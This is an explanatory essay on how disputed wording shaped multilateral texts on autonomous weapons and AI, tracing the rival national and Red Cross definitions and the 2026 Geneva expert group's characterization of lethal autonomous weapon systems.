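# Disputes over definitions in multilateral AI negotiations, and what they decided

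## What a definition does in an international text

Since 2014 states have negotiated a series of shared texts about artificial intelligence (AI). These include texts on autonomous weapons, resolutions of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, declarations by leaders and defence ministries, a recommendation agreed among the richer economies, a European treaty and the declarations of the AI summits. Much of the argument in these talks has been over wording, including what makes a weapon autonomous, how much control a person must keep over it, what an AI system is and which models count as "frontier" models. The diplomats involved say these disagreements are substantive. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the main talks on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026, argued that "words matter" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN delegates. He saw a tension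 between military necessity and humanitarian concerns behind the disputes over wording.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a term in a treaty has its ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, unless the parties intended a special meaning. A definition is the clearest way to show that intention. The Convention covers only treaties, but diplomats tend to read resolutions and declarations with much the same care because they expect to see the same words again.

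### Scope, trigger and content

A term can fix the scope of a text, meaning the systems, actors or uses it covers. It can trigger a duty by marking when the duty begins. Or it can set the duty's content, meaning what a party has to do. Three invented clauses show how much a single word can change each of these.

A definition can determine which weapons a protocol covers. For example, a protocol might apply to "weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention." That wording excludes a program that picks out targets and then waits for an officer to fire. It also excludes a homing missile that a pilot sends after one chosen ship and that finishes the attack alone. If "and" were changed to "or", the protocol would cover both. Many armed forces already own such missiles, so many more governments would risk limits on weapons they already have.

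Changing one word in a trigger can change when a duty applies. A text might say, "A party shall notify the others when a model developed on its territory causes serious harm." If "risks" replaces "causes", the models and the duty to notify stay the same, but the notice is due before any accident, perhaps because of a worrying test result, and somebody has to decide how worrying the result must be.

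Changing one word can change the content of a duty. Under the rule "An operator shall approve every attack", the weapon cannot attack without approval. If "monitor" replaces "approve", that requirement disappears, and a state could comply by having one tired officer watch forty attacks at once on a screen.

In real texts the same phrase often does more than one of these things. In den Bosch asked his listeners whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has intervened. He thought probably not, but admitted that the line was hard to draw. If unboxing did count, almost no weapon would fit a definition based on the absence of human intervention, and an operator could satisfy a duty to intervene just by opening the box.

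Governments also trade the scope of a definition against the strictness of the rules attached to it. A government can accept a strict prohibition if the definition excludes its own weapons, or a broad definition if the duties are mild. This is why the treatment of existing defensive systems was among the points in den Bosch listed as controversial in the work on a definition. It is also why a text's ambition is hard to judge from its definition article alone.

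### The law already in force

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, underlies every text on military AI. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target or calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. IHL also bans weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately.

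These rules hold whatever vocabulary a new text adopts. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed in resolution 80/57 that nobody may use a weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with IHL. A clause that repeats such a rule therefore adds little, except perhaps clarity. Governments in the weapons talks have long disagreed about whether the existing rules are enough. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that IHL already governs autonomous technologies, while most governments present held that the laws of war were not designed with automated targeting in mind.

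### Where states negotiate

That conference brought together the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through added protocols, five so far. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, unlike those of some weapons treaties. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) each year from 2014 to 2016. They then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, the Geneva expert group, which has met since 2017 and is open to any party. In September 2026 the group agreed on a report that describes what such weapons are, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards possible treaty talks.

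The CCW decides by consensus, though the *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) set no voting majority for decisions and only refer to an article of the Convention. The parties gave the expert group a mandate, reprinted in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), that explicitly required it to do its work and adopt its report by consensus, in ten days of meetings a year.

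In the UN General Assembly, every member state has a vote and a majority can adopt a text over objections. But its resolutions are generally only recommendations, so the Assembly can press the CCW but cannot instruct it. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a resolution on 29 October 2026, amid broad support for international controls on AI weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, quotes the Assembly's draft resolution from a year earlier, which called on the CCW parties to finish their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

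Other bodies deal with civilian AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies, issues recommendations through its Council. These are not binding, but members are expected to act on them, and lawmakers elsewhere have borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drafts treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The European Union passes laws, so a court may have to apply each term to a company.

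The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, are the loosest forum. A government that dislikes the wording of a summit declaration can decline to join it, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in 2025, and the other states can still adopt it.

### What a word costs

*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes consensus as the absence of a formal objection. A state can therefore join a consensus on a text it dislikes. But a single objection can block agreement, so a disputed word has to be settled on terms the most reluctant government will accept. Other governments may stay silent and rely on that government to object. Ebo and Prizeman point out that a lone objector can look isolated when a wider group quietly agrees with it.

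The bargaining also stays open until the end. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's working draft for the Geneva group, warns that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Its opening phrase, which would confine the description of LAWS to the scope of the CCW, was in square brackets, which usually means that delegates have not agreed on the words inside. Delegates can therefore trade a concession on one paragraph for a word in another, and a deal that looked finished in the spring can fail in the last week.

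*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week of the November 2026 conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to "negotiate" a binding protocol. By half past three on the last night, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger verb. Løvold favours a treaty and sharply criticises the outcome, but his description of it matches JURIST's account that work will continue for two more years and the decision on legal form will wait until the drafting is over.

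An objector can also use procedure as leverage. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that at the CCW's 2024 annual meeting, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, and the parties ended up meeting informally. When a group cannot agree on its conclusions, the chair may write a summary instead of an agreed text. According to Digital Watch, the Geneva group resorted to this in 2021 after failing to agree on how to reflect its discussions.

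When a text is put to a vote, a word that three states object to loses it only three votes. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, states can vote on a single paragraph and then on the whole text. Ebo and Prizeman count 160 such separate votes at the eightieth session, when 49 of the 63 adopted proposals went to a vote. They also describe how the Arms Trade Treaty was negotiated under a consensus rule and then put to a vote. In March 2013 North Korea, Iran and Syria objected to the final draft. Delegates then argued over whether overwhelming support could count as "consensus", and the president of the conference ruled that it did not. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

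States can also walk out of a consensus forum and write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. Under the rules that UNODA publishes, two thirds of the parties present and voting can decide a matter of substance at meetings under the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia and China have not joined that treaty. The trade-off is between stronger wording and wider participation. In den Bosch had this sort of trade-off in mind when he said that he preferred a slower agreement with everybody on board to a quick one with little support among the militarily significant states. Mexico has argued the contrary for years, as it regards consensus in disarmament as a veto that serves a few governments. Whether stronger wording is worth the loss of participants depends on how far a treaty changes the conduct of states outside it.

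Consensus also appeals to drafters because words that everyone has accepted become "agreed language", which negotiators can reuse later without a new dispute. Ebo and Prizeman observe that words adopted by a vote are less likely to gain this status. So even a phrase that was hard to agree on in Geneva may be accepted in New York with little argument, at least until a government changes its position.

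### Vague words, recorded statements and memoranda

Negotiators who cannot agree on a precise word often settle for a vague one, frequently on purpose. Papić argues in *In Defense of Uncertainty* that indeterminate rules are inevitable in international law because states' interests differ so much and the subjects are complicated. She also thinks such rules can be useful. The expert group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 is one example of vague wording. It told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty and those that didn't both worked under that mandate for three years, but they still disagreed at the end.

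A term can be general without being vague. "Weapon" is general because it covers many things, including things nobody has invented yet, but most readers agree on what belongs under it. "Appropriate" is vague because its limits are unclear, and each government can set them where it likes. A general term tends to widen a commitment. When a term is vague, whoever applies it decides part of what the commitment means, and in practice that is usually the state that owns the system.

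Governments also protect themselves by putting their own reading on record. In an explanation of vote, a state says how it understands a text or which parts trouble it. France and the United Kingdom did this in 2013, when they joined the consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development but questioned its notion of a "symbiotic" relationship between the two. A state can go further and dissociate itself from parts of a text. In July 2025 the United States let a UN working group on digital security adopt its final report, but dissociated itself from four passages over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Ebo and Prizeman, who collect these cases, worry that the practice encourages an "à la carte" approach to agreements.

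Such statements are good evidence of what a government believes it has agreed to, though they do not alter the text. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows two delegations drawing opposite conclusions from the Geneva group's 2026 report days after the group adopted it. Russia welcomed the report, saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to choose their own methods of human control. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements.

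An explanatory memorandum, by contrast, accompanies the text and explains what its terms mean, often with examples. The OECD has published one on its definition of an AI system, and Council of Europe treaties come with explanatory reports. Drafters find them useful because an example or exclusion that states would dispute in the main text may be accepted in the commentary, although it carries less weight there. The answer to whether a borderline program is covered may appear only in the memorandum, and a state that dislikes the answer can say that it never agreed to that part.

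### How to tell what a word decided

The same test works for definitions of weapons and of chatbots. The first step is to compare the drafts with the adopted text and see whether the changes in wording brought any systems, actors or duties into the text's scope or took any out. If not, the changes were cosmetic. The second step is to ask whether states would have committed to more or less under the rival wording.

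That last question is hard to answer because nobody can rerun a negotiation. A vote on a single paragraph is about the best evidence available. Ebo and Prizeman report that in 2018 two states objected to references to ammunition in an outcome document on small arms. The conference voted on those paragraphs and then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. The references widened the document's scope to include ammunition, but only because the rules let a majority keep them. Under strict consensus, they would probably have been removed.

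Where there was no vote, the evidence is weaker. It consists of what a government said when it refused a word, whether it accepted the same word in a forum with less binding texts, and what its delegates had authority to sign. Løvold writes that delegates murmured in the corridors in November 2026 that the Russians had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If that is right, no synonym would have won a treaty mandate that night, and the choice of "elaborate" recorded a refusal that Moscow had already decided on.

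## Rival definitions of an autonomous weapon, 2012 to 2023

The US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons in November 2012, before the Geneva talks began. Its internal directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), applied the term to a weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Over the next eleven years, other governments and the Red Cross brought their own definitions to the talks. These ranged from definitions that included air defences navies had used for decades to definitions that no existing weapon met.

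### Selecting and engaging

The directive classifies a weapon by whether a person or the weapon picks the individual target. If a pilot chooses one aircraft and the missile then steers itself, the weapon is semi-autonomous. A missile whose seeker switches on late in flight is also semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets the crew chose. A weapon that searches an area and picks among the vehicles it finds is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

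The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, kept this distinction and clarified one part of it. An operator can select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. A munition sent after any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, because the operator has not selected a target. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version dropped "human" before "operator". This changed little, since both versions define an operator as a person.

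The US directive requires senior officials to approve any weapon that meets its definition before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not ban any weapons. The 2012 and 2023 versions both exempt supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vessels or vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems do not target people. Neither version covers mines or cyber weapons. A treaty banning everything within the US definition would have outlawed the automatic mode of missile defences such as Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980.

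The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, uses nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement on that year's Geneva session, treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's reason is that force used this way has effects that are hard to anticipate and control, which makes it harder for the user to obey the law. The definition arguably covers landmines too, which UNODA's *What are LAWS?* includes among the most common weapons with autonomous functions. A ban on the whole category would therefore have been very broad, and the ICRC did not ask for one.

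### Definitions that no existing weapon met

British military doctrine in the 2010s used a far narrower definition. It counted a system as autonomous only if the system could understand higher-level intent and direction, so that a commander could explain the purpose of an operation and leave the machine to work out what to do. The *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) of the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS lists this test, without naming a country, among the attributes that delegations proposed in April 2018. A missile that recognises a ship by its radar outline cannot understand the purpose of the attack, so under the British test it is merely automated. According to *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, an article in the Indian magazine Seminar, British officials held that no existing weapon met their definition. On that view, a ban based on the British definition would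 have applied only to future weapons that could understand a commander's intent.

Russia (2018) reached the same result by exclusion. Its working paper for the April session proposed that existing highly automated systems should not count as LAWS, and that the group should discuss only future weapons with "advanced" artificial intelligence. Russia also refused to discuss drones under this heading. It did share its defence ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers unmanned equipment that performs military tasks autonomously, under remote control or both. The definition oddly includes remotely piloted drones but excludes munitions, including any missile that searches for its own target.

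France divided weapons into fully and partially autonomous ones and wanted to ban only the fully autonomous ones, meaning those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. An army seems unlikely to buy such a weapon. *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 2*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, quotes the campaign organisation Article 36, which called France's approach a "fantastical and unhelpful basis for boundary definition".

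China's definition was the narrowest. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, quotes the five features from China's April 2018 position paper:

- lethality;
- autonomy, in the sense that no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- "impossibility for termination", so that nobody can stop the device after it starts;
- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets;
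- evolution, so that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon falls outside this definition if it has an off switch or any ability to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, such as a tank from a bus. The fourth feature, indiscriminate effect, also makes a ban nearly redundant, because international humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

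Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) instead used the five features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states could ban on the model of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous, but people had to be able to suspend them at any time and use them in compliance with IHL. Each country would choose its own measures for these. Many weapons fit neither category, although China presented the two as a complete classification. For example, a missile is not acceptable if nobody can suspend it after launch. If it also attacks only radars and learns nothing in flight, it has at most three of the five features, so it is not unacceptable either.

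### What a high threshold allows

A government can support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any of its own if it defines them narrowly enough. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. Under China's five-feature definition, such a ban would not have affected Chinese arms programmes, and China could still have built the weapons it was forbidden to use. The campaign still put China on its list of countries calling for a ban, with an asterisk.

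A high threshold for what counts as an autonomous weapon can also serve governments that want no new law, because if no existing weapon meets it, there is nothing to regulate yet. Russia complained in 2018 of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", partly because no lethal autonomous weapons systems were in operation. At that session Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and the United States all rejected negotiating new law. The American position complicates the theory that states choose definitions to protect their arsenals. The United States used a low threshold in its domestic policy, even though its own missile defences met it, and protected those systems by opposing a treaty.

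Defence ministries had reason to worry about definitions that set a low threshold for autonomy. If a ban covered everything that selects and engages targets, crews and towns that rely on automated defences would be easier to hit. A ship facing several incoming missiles has seconds to respond, and its close-in guns may detect, choose and fire faster than a crew can. Delegates in April 2018 disagreed about whether such guns belonged in the talks. They also heard a presentation on a defence against rockets, artillery and mortars that used automation for speed and allowed operators to intervene. Russia went further and argued that machines often aim better than people, so more autonomy could mean fewer mistaken strikes on civilians.

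But a ban can apply to part of a broad category. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and armies still use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The Pentagon's directive similarly classes missile defences as autonomous but exempts them from senior review. So the air-defence argument is a strong objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but not to defining them broadly.

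### From levels of autonomy to critical functions

Definitions took up most of the Geneva expert group's first session, in November 2017, according to *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a commentary from the Danish Institute for International Studies. One popular idea was to rank weapons on a scale from remote control to full autonomy and regulate those above a certain level. By April 2018, delegations were stressing that autonomy is a spectrum and that it would be hard to say at what point it becomes a problem.

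A single scale also mixes functions that matter with functions that don't. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but cannot fire without its pilot may well rank higher for overall autonomy than a fixed gun that chooses whom to shoot, although the gun raises the harder legal questions. Experts at a side event in April 2018 concluded that it makes more sense to speak of autonomous functions than of autonomous systems, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*.

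The United States disliked levels for another reason. Its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) argued that the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. The sophistication of the software would then be no more relevant than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. On this view, the British and Chinese tests use the wrong criteria, understanding and learning. The United States also expected any technical categories to go out of date.

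Delegates came to call selecting and engaging targets the "critical functions". In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty on meaningful human control over those functions. Russia rejected this approach, arguing in a paper that a definition based on identifying a target and ordering the strike would include weapons already in service, and would suggest that people want to take these tasks back from machines. The definition did cover existing weapons, and other governments liked it largely for that reason.

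Some delegations thought the two functions left out too much and wanted the description to include learning and adaptation. Others disagreed over the word "lethal". China considered lethality essential and argued that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. The American directive also covers non-lethal force, and the ICRC's test refers to force without requiring it to be lethal, so a weapon that attacks an empty radar station would count.

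### Whether to define first

Russia thought progress would be difficult without first agreeing on a working definition, and China called the definition "the key of negotiating any practical control measures". Defining first is reasonable, because a government can't judge a prohibition until it knows which of its weapons it would have to give up. Delegates who mean different things by LAWS can also misunderstand each other for a week, as apparently happened.

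Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a mandate to negotiate, under which states would have worked out the definition alongside the rules. In April 2018, some delegations said more bluntly that policy should drive definitions and not the other way around. The United States, which did not want a treaty, made the best argument for this view. It pointed out that states generally write a legal definition for a particular rule. The CCW's protocol on mines, for example, defines a "remotely-delivered mine" to establish which mines certain restrictions cover. The United States concluded that, since nobody had agreed on a rule, the group needed no working definition and could make do with a general understanding of the weapons' characteristics.

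When talks run by consensus, having to agree on a definition first lets any government block them before they reach the question of duties. Russia's requirements for a definition were also very hard to meet. The text had to describe the types of weapon and the conditions of their production, testing and use, allow for future development, and be understood in the same way by scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. Reaching Critical Will's 2023 newsletter alleges that certain states drew out the search for definitions to prevent new rules. This is a campaigner's judgement about motives, which the working papers cannot prove, but Russia's record is at least consistent with it. A 2018 Russian paper demanded a definition but rejected the kind that later had the widest support. In 2024 Russia was still telling the UN that the lack of an agreed definition complicated the talks.

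China's position is harder to interpret. In November 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, it warned against waiting to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten". But in April 2018 it proposed a definition so narrow that it would cover almost no weapons.

### Prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest

Under the two-tier approach, a text would describe autonomous weapons broadly, prohibit some of them and regulate the others. A state with missile defences could accept this broad definition if its defences fell into the regulated tier. By 2022 the idea had enough backing that the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, in its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), listed an option that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" among the proposals before it. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a treaty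 along two-tier lines.

Under the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, states disagreed about which weapons belonged in each tier. The ICRC wanted to prohibit those that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, including weapons that learn new targets during use. States could keep the rest under strict limits. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to be able to intervene and switch them off. A naval gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea could meet those conditions.

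France and China kept their high thresholds but used them to mark the prohibited tier. Seven states, among them the United States and the United Kingdom, submitted draft articles in 2023 that based their prohibitions on existing international humanitarian law. The ICRC would have banned a weapon that searches for enemy soldiers and kills them. Under the French threshold, an army could use such a weapon as long as it stayed within the chain of command and the attack was lawful. Under the Chinese threshold, an off switch would keep it out of the prohibited tier.

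Two tiers therefore help only if the regulated tier sets real limits. China's version left the measures for acceptable weapons to each government, so a broad description would have constrained China very little. Russia had objected in 2018 to any definition that sorted weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to the political preferences of some states, an objection that applies to any two-tier approach.

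### What the 2019 and 2023 texts left undefined

In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed a set of guiding principles that the group had developed. The principles affirm that IHL applies to the weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions about their use. Neither the principles nor the group's 2019 report defines the weapons. Both texts refer to "weapons systems based on emerging technologies in the area of LAWS", without specifying which weapons that phrase covers. According to Digital Watch, the report said that a common understanding of the concepts and characteristics could aid further work, and listed the characteristics among the issues needing more study. Governments could agree to the principles without deciding which weapons they covered, because the principles mostly repeated law that applies to every weapon.

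The group came closer in 2023 under Flávio Damico, a Brazilian ambassador. At the end of the March session, Damico (2023), in *Closing Remarks of the Chair*, counted ten proposals that governments had submitted in 2022 and five more from 2023. His draft of the *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), circulated that May, said that possible measures should address weapons that, once activated, can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets, without further human intervention". Because "and" joins the four verbs, the wording is a little narrower than the ICRC's. It would cover a missile defence system, which does all four, but not a landmine, which doesn't track anything.

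The ICRC reported wide support for this functional approach, but the group did not agree on it. The meeting excluded observer states, international organisations and civil society on the last day at Russia's insistence, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), and it finished in the early hours of Saturday. The adopted text, published in French as the *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), replaces the definition with a sentence saying that characterization should take into account how the technologies may develop.

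The report still outlined a two-tier scheme. It concluded that states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law", which Article 36 called circular. It also concluded that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target, the duration and the area of operation, and train the operators. The prohibition only restated existing law, so the missing definition made no difference to it, but the definition mattered more for the limits. The draft sentence would have made it hard for a government running an automated missile defence to deny that the limits covered its system. Because the report omitted that sentence, Russia could accept the limits and still maintain, as it had in 2018, that the weapons it already owned were not LAWS.

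## How the Geneva group described autonomous weapons in 2026

The Geneva expert group ended its 2023 session without agreeing on a description of the weapons it was discussing. It agreed on one in 2026, in paragraph 25 of the report on its 2024 to 2026 sessions. Roughly, the paragraph covers any combination of weapons and other components that can find, choose and attack a target, and can kill people in doing so, without intervention by a human operator.

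The group calls this a characterization, not a definition. It identifies the systems the rest of the report covers, and later paragraphs set out the prohibitions and limits. Under sub-paragraph C, states can still modify the description and add or remove types of weapon. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly called it a "working characterization", which made it easier to accept. France also pointed out that international humanitarian law would still apply to any weapon the paragraph left out.

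The fullest account of the last week of drafting is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of meeting transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. The UN does not treat them as official records, and they contain mistakes. For example, "with lethal force", the phrase delegates argued about most, sometimes appears as "with little force".

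The session was due to end on Friday 4 September. That day the chair, Robert in den Bosch, suspended the meeting until 7:30 p.m. and stopped the clock, a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past its deadline while keeping its official end date. According to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), the group reached agreement overnight.

Almost every phrase in the main sentence of the group's description changed between 2024 and 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, printed the group's provisionally agreed wording from November 2024. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contains the next version, and South Africa's delegate read out the June 2026 version at the final session. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the adopted sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

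| Element | November 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts fit together | "integrated combination" | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | "technological components operating together" |
| Functions | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "identify, select, and engage" | "identify, select and engage" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
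| Test | components "enable the system to" | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Lethality | only in the weapons' name | only in the weapons' name | only in the weapons' name | "results in loss of life" |
| Person who does not intervene | "human user" | "human operator" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

### Identifying, selecting and engaging

The American and Red Cross definitions list two functions, selecting and attacking a target. The November 2024 draft added "identify" but joined it to "select" with "and/or", so a weapon qualified if it attacked a target that it had either identified or selected. By December 2025 the draft no longer included "or", and a weapon had to identify, select and attack a target to qualify.

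If a soldier picks one truck out of five on a screen, and the weapon then only has to recognise that truck again before it fires, the weapon has identified and engaged the target, but a person selected it. The 2024 wording arguably covered this weapon, but the later versions do not. Italy's delegate also read the June draft as requiring autonomy in all three functions.

South Africa wanted the description to say "positively identify", which it thought would help with accountability. That would be a sensible rule for using a weapon, but in a description it would have excluded weapons that fire without reliably identifying their targets, so the rules would not have covered them. The adopted text omits "positively".

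The changes to how the text describes the person mattered less. The United States asked for "human being" because "human" is awkward as a noun and because the main UN treaty on civil and political rights uses the longer term. Replacing "operator", which is a role, with someone "operating the system" makes it a little clearer that a commander who only plans an attack does not count. But the June draft also dropped the words "in the execution of these tasks", which had tied the intervention to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Without them, a government could perhaps argue that an operator who only adjusts a drone's route has intervened.

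### Lethality

Russia argued that the description should cover only weapons that kill people, because the word "lethal" is in the group's mandate. On the morning of 31 August, Russia asked for the words "causing death to a person". The United States and India preferred "with lethal force". India was also willing to delete sub-paragraph B, which keeps a lethal weapon within the description even when its user only injures people or destroys objects with it.

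Many other governments objected. Panama asked whether a weapon would no longer fit the description if a civilian lost a limb but survived. It also pointed out that IHL does not define lethal force and protects civilians from injury as well as death. Switzerland suggested "force" alone. Brazil suggested "physical force", which would still have left out systems with no physical effects. It thought anyone who wanted to exclude more should explain what.

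In den Bosch put "with lethal force" into the draft that afternoon. According to the United Nations transcript, he told Panama that he needed the phrase to get consensus and that sub-paragraph B protected Panama's position. He did not want to describe the result of an attack, because nobody knows the result until the weapon has fired. Russia answered that "lethal force" had no definition in international law and proposed "lethal consequences" or "lethal impact".

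The dispute was still unresolved on 3 September. That day the chair, in den Bosch, circulated a revised report but, according to the United Nations transcript, asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because it might change again. The phrase the group finally adopted, "in a way that results in loss of life", describes a result and is closer to Russia's suggestions than to the chair's.

The words "is capable of" made the description workable. Before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record that they "govern the whole of what follows, including the manner of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A weapon can therefore qualify before it has killed anyone. A missile that can kill a crew fits the description even if it hits an empty radar station. Pakistan had asked for this reading on 31 August, when it said it could consider "lethal force" only if the phrase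 described the force a system can apply and not the outcome of a particular attack.

The dispute took far more time than its effect on scope justified, because nearly anything that can destroy a vehicle can also kill the people inside it. The phrase leaves out devices that can only disable or injure, such as a jammer or a laser that dazzles. Sub-paragraph B does not cover them either, because it deals only with weapons that could have killed. Russia had wanted to leave out attacks that damaged only infrastructure, but the capability test does not exclude them.

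### Capability or purpose

China's proposals on design would have changed the description much more. On the afternoon of 31 August it asked the group to limit the description to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device that marks or lights up battlefield targets. In extreme circumstances such a device might hit and kill someone, but China did not think that should make it a lethal autonomous weapon. India also preferred "designed to", though it said this was not a red line.

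But China's wording would have excluded far more than marker flares. The maker of an anti-tank drone can say it designed the drone to destroy armour and the crew's deaths are incidental. Makers of anti-ship missiles and most air defences can make the same argument. Under a purpose test, whether the rules applied could depend on the purpose the manufacturer documented.

In den Bosch argued that weapons are often used for purposes their designers never planned, citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already uses a purpose test. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, so white phosphorus shells that armies class as smoke munitions can fall outside it. In den Bosch made clear that he did not consider that protocol a model. Switzerland added that a design test would shift attention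 from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

Delegates also debated small differences in wording. The chair's afternoon draft described components "that operate together to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland warned that readers could take "to" as a reference to design and intent. India liked the phrase because it seemed to fall between "designed to" and "can". Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan asked to restore "can", and the group ended up with "is capable of".

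Under the understanding that in den Bosch recorded on 4 September, the characterization does not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function. He said the group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them. A government that later argued for a purpose test would have to explain why it had not objected to this understanding.

China lost this point, but its position had changed considerably since 2018. The sentence it proposed no longer required a weapon to learn for itself or be impossible to switch off.

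### Who picked the target

A capability test alone could cover many ordinary homing missiles, since a seeker that can follow one chosen ship may also be able to find another. Sub-paragraph A addresses this by excluding a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, themselves. Designing or programming a weapon to attack a certain set of potential targets is not enough to exclude it. Brazil's delegate explained that the drafters meant the exclusion for fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves to a target that somebody has chosen.

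Most of the dispute was over the phrase "group of targets". The ICRC feared that readers would take it to mean a category, such as tanks in general. A weapon sent out to find any tank would then fall outside the description, even though it selected which tank to destroy. Pakistan made the same argument, saying that soldiers usually describe a group of targets by its characteristics. If such a group counted, the exclusion would cancel the rule before it and the paragraph would cover "very little".

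The ICRC wanted "group of specific targets", which Russia would not accept, while Mexico and Austria preferred not to mention groups. In den Bosch kept "specific group of targets", reasoning that if each target had to be specific, there was no point in mentioning a group. To address the concern about this wording, he recorded an understanding on 4 September that the expression means a grouping the personnel have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation". It does not include a category within which the system picks its own targets, so the description still covers a weapon that works this way.

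In den Bosch's reading of a group was almost what Pakistan had asked him to put on record, and it also matches the Pentagon's rule on groups of targets. When he invited comments, only Türkiye took the floor. It called the characterization descriptive and open to future understandings, but did not dispute his reading of a group. The understanding was oral, so it carries less weight than the text, but it is good evidence of what the governments in the room thought they were accepting.

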